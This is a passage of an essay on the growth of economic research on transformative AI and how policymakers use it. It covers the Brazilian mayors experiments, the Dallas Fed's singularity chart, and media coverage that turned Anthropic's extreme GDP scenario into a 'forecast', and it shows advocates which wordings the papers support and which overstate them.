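The explanations that fit best are the difficulty of entering the field and concern about what colleagues will think, because economists published more once both changed. The organisers of the NBER workshop gave authors the premise and somewhere to publish, so an author didn't have to believe in transformative AI, persuade a sceptical editor or explain the choice of topic. Eight qualifying studies followed, several by economists who had written little or nothing on the subject. Oswald and Stern would have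 predicted roughly this if senior people acted together. The Digitalist Papers also moved from twelve essays on AI and democracy in the first volume, in September 2024, to transformative AI in the second, fifteen months later, as Wladawsky-Berger recounts.

Newcomers can now also learn from a Stanford course on the economics of transformative AI. It has at least twenty numbered sessions, most with slides and recordings online, including several on extinction risk (one of them with Jones) and one on AI governance. Economists have probably worried less about looking credulous since July 2026, when many prominent economists signed "We Must Act Now".

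AI also improved a lot over the same period, so some of the growth must come from economists who changed their minds about the technology. The timing doesn't show how much of the growth came from this and how much from the invitations. Both probably mattered, since few senior economists would have accepted such an invitation in 2019.

Economists are still drawn to studying existing AI, and this attraction may be getting stronger. Every new model gives them more data and more questions that they can answer within a year, and many of them choose to work on those questions. Better AI could therefore increase the number of papers on transformative AI without increasing their share of AI research.

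Growiec's complaint about journals hasn't been properly tested yet, because most of the field's growth came through invited volumes, working papers and AI companies' own publications. By about 2028, we should know whether most of the 2025 working papers reached journals. If they do as well as other theoretical papers by equally well-known authors, Growiec was unlucky or chose an unusually frightening topic. If most are still working papers, editors and referees deserve much more of the blame than the climate survey suggests.

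## How policymakers use economists' research

One participant in the online discussion of April 2026 asked the others for more papers that take transformative AI seriously, saying that an unusual claim is much easier to put to a policymaker with many supporting arguments. The commentator who started the discussion had said that governments listen to economists more than to most other academics, so if economists ignore transformative AI, governments will too.

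Economists' papers help an advocate only if officials care what economists write, reading research can change what officials do, and the papers support the advocate's claims. Advocates' most common mistake is citing papers that don't support their claims.

### Whether officials listen to economists

Policy documents cite social science fairly often. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) looked up more than 18 million publications from 2010–2019 in Overton, an index of policy documents from around the world, and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them at least once. The share was highest in the social sciences and humanities, but that category includes subjects such as history as well as economics, so the study doesn't show that economics ranks first. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) name economics, health, social care and the environment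 as subjects in which policy documents cite academic work often enough for researchers to analyse the pattern.

Fang and colleagues also found that policy documents are slow to cite new publications and favour articles and reviews over other types. Most papers on transformative AI date from 2025 or 2026, and many are still working papers, so a low number of official citations today would be weak evidence that officials aren't interested. Trammell and Korinek's survey probably has the best chance of being cited, because it is a review and has appeared in a journal.

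Officials can cite economists without doing what they recommend. The sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman discuss this in *The influence of economists on public policy* (2015), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog. Economics is the only social science with its own office in the White House, and economists control a major branch of American policy through the Federal Reserve. Yet years of broad agreement among economists on carbon taxes have not made the taxes much easier to sell to voters. When economists disagree, as they do on the minimum wage, every politician can find one who shares their view. Blinder (2024), an economist who has worked in government, likewise calls economists' influence on policy largely a myth.

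According to Hirschman and Berman, expert advice is most likely to affect a decision directly when politicians have already accepted that the decision is technical, as with interest rates in countries with independent central banks, or when nobody has yet worked out the options, as in the middle of a financial crisis. Transformative AI arguably fits the second case, since no government has settled on a response to machines that can do most jobs. This gives economists a reason to publish early, before parties have taken fixed positions.

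Hirschman and Berman think economists have more influence through the tools they give to everyone else. Politicians did not talk about "the economy" until economists had built the national accounts in the middle of the 20th century. Once a government requires cost-benefit analysis of new rules, the costs become visible and effects that nobody can quantify tend to drop out of the debate. Jones's models of extinction risk could matter even if no minister reads them, because they show how to include a danger that an ordinary analysis would leave out.

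But the same tools can work against an advocate. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Did economists move Democrats to the right*, Berman argues that the spread of economic reasoning through government limited which policies people considered, especially among Democrats. Once a discussion is in economists' terms, someone who wants to ban a dangerous kind of AI outright may end up debating how much risk to accept in return for how much growth.

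### What mayors did with research findings

The best evidence on whether research changes policy comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local decisions. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments there with the national confederation of municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

In the first experiment, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They were then offered the result of a real study in exchange for some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. They would give up more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from countries as poor as Brazil. After seeing a result, officials on average moved their estimates towards it. About a quarter didn't change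 their estimates, but Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials accepted only the findings they liked.

The second experiment measured whether mayors adopted a policy after hearing the research on it. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described the findings of several studies showing that such letters work and handed out a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points.

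That is a large effect for a 45-minute session. The effect per invitation is smaller because most of the invited mayors did not attend. If the session affected only those who attended, the 881 invitations led about 33 more municipalities to use reminder letters.

The letters were an easier case than transformative AI in nearly every respect. They are cheap, a town can stop sending them at any time, and randomised trials had measured their effect. The growth models have no sample that could impress an official, and some of the policies they bear on would cost a noticeable share of GDP. Hjort and colleagues say it is still unknown whether information would have the same effect on expensive or difficult policies. They also concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. If so, the research matters less than who presents it, and in this case researchers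 from well-known universities and a trusted association of municipalities presented it.

The experiment suggests that delivering research to officials is worthwhile. These mayors valued the findings, and many acted on them, but most had not looked for the research themselves. Even a good paper on transformative AI will probably have no effect in a minister's office unless someone takes it there.

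### Human extinction on a Dallas Fed chart

The best-known official treatment of transformative AI is a short article published in June 2025 on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr chart US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extend the line to 2050 under four scenarios. In the first, growth stays at its historical rate of about 1.9% a year. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence. GDP per person rises steeply in the benign version because machines can produce everything, and falls to zero in the other because the machines have killed everyone.

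Wynne and Derr call both singularity lines hypothetical and write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They say economists have explored the implications of both scenarios, but they name none of those economists in the text. The Dallas Fed added three links to earlier work to the article in November 2025. Wynne and Derr consider the 0.3-point scenario more reasonable and describe its effect as "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

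That scenario is very cautious, because it comes from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, which runs from 0.3 to 3 percentage points a year with a median of 1.5. Ten years at 0.3 points would leave Americans about 3% richer than they would otherwise have been, compared with about 16% at 1.5 points and about a third at 3 points. The chart omits a wide range of outcomes between the line that Wynne and Derr preferred and the two they dismissed.

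The chart was shared much more widely than the sentence saying there is little evidence. Moneywise reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark shared it, the *Financial Times* cited it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank based a client note on it. In *Who's right about AI*, the *Financial Times* columnist Thornhill remarked on how rarely a central bank models human extinction, and wrote that "the bank also considered" a singularity. The bank's article ends with the standard notice that its views are its authors' and not the bank's. Nobody modelled extinction in the usual sense, either. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey complains that neither singularity line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, and that a central bank shouldn't publish what he regards as science fiction.

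Richey is right about the lines, but they did make extinction easier to mention. After June 2025, a bank's strategist could raise the subject with clients by pointing to a chart with the Federal Reserve's name on it. This supports the argument for citations, but slightly awkwardly, because the chart contained no research on extinction, while Jones's papers, which do, had been available for up to two years. An advocate can honestly say that two Dallas Fed researchers included extinction among their scenarios, but it would be misleading to leave out that they gave it little weight, and an official who opened the article would quickly find out.

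### Speeches, slides and lists of policies

Other central bankers have used "transformative" to mean something much milder. In a March 2026 speech, the Philadelphia Fed (2026) set out three scenarios. In the highest, AI is "truly transformative" and long-run productivity growth is "noticeably higher than 2-and-a-quarter percent". An economy with 3% productivity growth would fit that description but fall well short of the research agenda's threshold for transformative AI, so the speech is not official recognition of transformative AI in the agenda's sense. The speaker declined to say which scenario was most likely and expected that it would take years to tell them apart.

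Another central banker's speech, on AI and jobs, is available from the Bank for International Settlements. Its reassurance is based on history, in which innovation eventually raised living standards broadly even when it hurt some workers at first. A footnote cites a Federal Reserve working paper on whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. All three inventions left people in charge of the work, and research on transformative AI does not assume that AI will do the same.

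Some economists take that research to central bankers in person. The Bank of England's website has slides by Korinek on what AGI would mean for monetary policy. They include Korinek's history of bottlenecks and the claim that AI could soon outperform people at all cognitive tasks. That claim is much stronger than anything in the Philadelphia speech, and a central banker may take it more seriously from a professor of economics than from a campaigner.

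In April 2025 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an online lecture for people who work on economic and financial policy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Economic and Financial Policy Making*, Uuk (2025) argued that AGI might come soon, quoting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says it could take a few years or decades. The slides also discuss the consequences for labour markets and inequality. It is sensible to cite a computer scientist on timing and use economics for the consequences, because economists have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, and most of their papers simply assume that it does.

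Surveys may be easier for officials to use than models, because officials can repeat the results to a committee without explaining a production function. In August 2026 the economics blog Money and Banking discussed what the Federal Reserve needs to know about AI, starting with the range of outcomes that serious people find plausible. It took that range from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of several hundred experts. The experts most often ranked AI with electricity and the car, and gave it about a one-in-three chance of reaching the level of the printing press.

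Officials also need policy options, and AI companies have begun to suggest some. NBER's rule against policy recommendations leaves a gap in the academic literature, which Google DeepMind's economists have tried to fill. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and whether they would work across different scenarios. The last criterion helps officials choose policies that would work in most scenarios without having to predict which one will occur.

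A longer DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and tax in conditions that range from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It favours a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Under this tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. If the full payment were $12,000 and shrank by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive $7,000, and someone who earned $24,000 would receive nothing. The assessment used an automated system with multiple agents, so officials who cite the paper's ranking are relying partly on software's judgements.

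Speeches and slides show that some officials have encountered the subject, but they are a poor measure of how many official documents use the research. Searching Overton for each of the thirty-odd papers entirely about transformative AI would give a much better measure.

### How a scenario became a forecast

On 17 October 2026, Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). Clark told an audience of economists, bankers and officials that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI was starting to speed up science, including the science of building AI. An IMF economist who knew the term only from growth theory, where it refers to output becoming infinite, would have thought the claim absurd.

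Clark started from the economic finding that for half a century countries have employed ever more researchers while each researcher has achieved less, because ideas are getting harder to find. Clark argued that the pace of invention should rise because AI can now do some of the research. Wynne and Derr cited the same finding, which they credited to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and also suggested that AI could help reverse the trend. They concluded that AI might make Americans a few thousand dollars richer by 2050, whereas Clark concluded that science would accelerate within years. The two conclusions differed because they were based on different expectations of how good AI would become.

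Clark also said that US GDP could grow from $30 trillion to $44 trillion, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). He acknowledged that this sounds "very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The $44 trillion figure matches the extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues had published for the Anthropic Institute a month earlier. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the dollar amounts for all their scenarios, which start from about $31 trillion in January 2026.

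| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Rise since January 2026 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | 8% | – |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 10% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 17% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 43% | +32.4% |

None of the scenarios came with a probability. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) attributed the $44 trillion to an internal company model that was "forecasting" it. The News International put "forecasts" in its headline and added that AI could "nearly double" US output. A doubling would take GDP to about $62 trillion, and around $2.6 trillion of the increase in the extreme scenario would happen without any AI. Within a day, news coverage had presented the most extreme of three hypothetical scenarios as a company forecast and roughly doubled the size of the increase.

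Some outlets reported the same research carefully. A month earlier, Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) had described three paths and said that knowledge workers might lose out on some of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discussed the lecture alongside an IMF staff note, which says that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains. Calling the research a "forecast" leaves out conditions like these.

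### Three claims and how to word them

Suppose an advocate is writing a page for a legislator and wants to say that AI could transform output within a few years, that it could ruin wages, and that governments spend too little on preventing extinction. Each claim has a paper that supports it well. For each paper, the table gives one sentence that it would justify and one that overstates its findings.

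| Claim | Best paper | Wording the paper permits | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output could change dramatically by 2030 | Korinek and colleagues' scenarios | "If AI did 30% of all work by 2030 and more than doubled productivity on it, US GDP would be about a third higher than without AI." | "Economists forecast that AI will nearly double US GDP by 2030." |
| Wages could collapse | Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* | "In a model where machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse. They recover if machines also automate research." | "Research proves that AGI will make workers poor." |
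| Governments should spend more on preventing extinction | Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* | "If the risk is 1% and money can remove a good part of it, spending several per cent of GDP is worthwhile. If the risk is very small or money achieves little, it isn't." | "A Stanford economist has shown that we must spend 16% of GDP on AI safety." |

The first overstatement omits the assumptions about AI and contains an arithmetic error. An advocate who prefers the substantial scenario could say that GDP would be 8% higher. That claim is less exciting, but it requires AI to do only 12% of all work.

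Korinek and Suh prove that wages collapse under some assumptions and rise forever under others, so their paper doesn't prove that wages will collapse. An advocate might reasonably argue that the assumptions behind the collapse are the realistic ones, but that argument needs evidence about AI that the paper doesn't contain.

The 16% in the last row is Jones's baseline result, so the sentence is close to something he wrote. But it leaves out that the best amount to spend is zero in a third of his random draws. The April commentator similarly reduced the work to an estimate that safety research gets a thirtieth of the funding it should. Any such ratio depends on the assumed risk and on how much the money can achieve, and a sceptical legislator will ask about both.

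Economists' papers can't support some claims. For example, their models can't support the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, because they take the probability of extinction as an input. An advocate who believes this needs evidence about AI systems to defend it, and can then cite Jones on what would follow.

### Objections to relying on citations

Hirschman and Berman observe that politicians pay most attention to advice that suits them, and that think tanks have made such advice easier to find. This partly supports the view that officials decide first and look for citations afterwards. The Brazilian results are some evidence against the strong version of that view, because officials there revised their estimates whether the news was good or bad. But tax reminders and nurseries divide politicians much less than AI regulation does. A citation can also be useful without changing anyone's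 beliefs, because an official who already worries about AI but is afraid of sounding foolish may need a respectable paper to cite before saying so.

Opponents can cite papers too, including the low projection by Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. An advocate who gives a legislator that paper along with the others, and notes that it assumes AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023, will be better prepared than one who leaves it out.

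Policymakers can also mistake several papers with overlapping authors for independent opinions. Korinek or Jones is an author of all six of these works: Trammell and Korinek's survey, Korinek and Suh's wage scenarios, Davidson and colleagues' paper on automated research (which Korinek co-wrote), the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, Jones and Tonetti on weak links, and Jones on safety spending. The authors also cite each other's work, as people in small fields do. None of this makes the mathematics wrong, but a policymaker who has read these six would learn more from Growiec's work from Warsaw, Restrepo's chapter on wages, or Kording and Marinescu's model, which a neuroscientist co-wrote, than from another paper by Korinek.

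Korinek and Jones are also both on leave at Anthropic. A hostile legislator is likely to bring this up, so the advocate does better to mention it first. The advocate can defend the theoretical papers by pointing out that anyone can check the algebra. The $44 trillion figure is harder to defend, because Anthropic's co-founder was quoting his own company's most dramatic scenario to finance officials. The best reply there is to open the online tool and let the legislator choose the assumptions.

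Economists have a more basic reason to be modest about what their research can achieve. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists who want to help, warns that economic forecasts have a mixed record and that it is easy to draw wrong conclusions about society. It also sketches how a study of growth might eventually reduce the danger. The study improves our understanding of inequality, which affects how people vote. Votes change leaders' incentives to regulate AI, and regulation alters the race between companies and so the chance of a catastrophe. Each link is plausible, but a correct paper could still make no difference if one of them failed. Giving the paper directly to the person who drafts the regulation skips most of these links, which is a good reason to do it.
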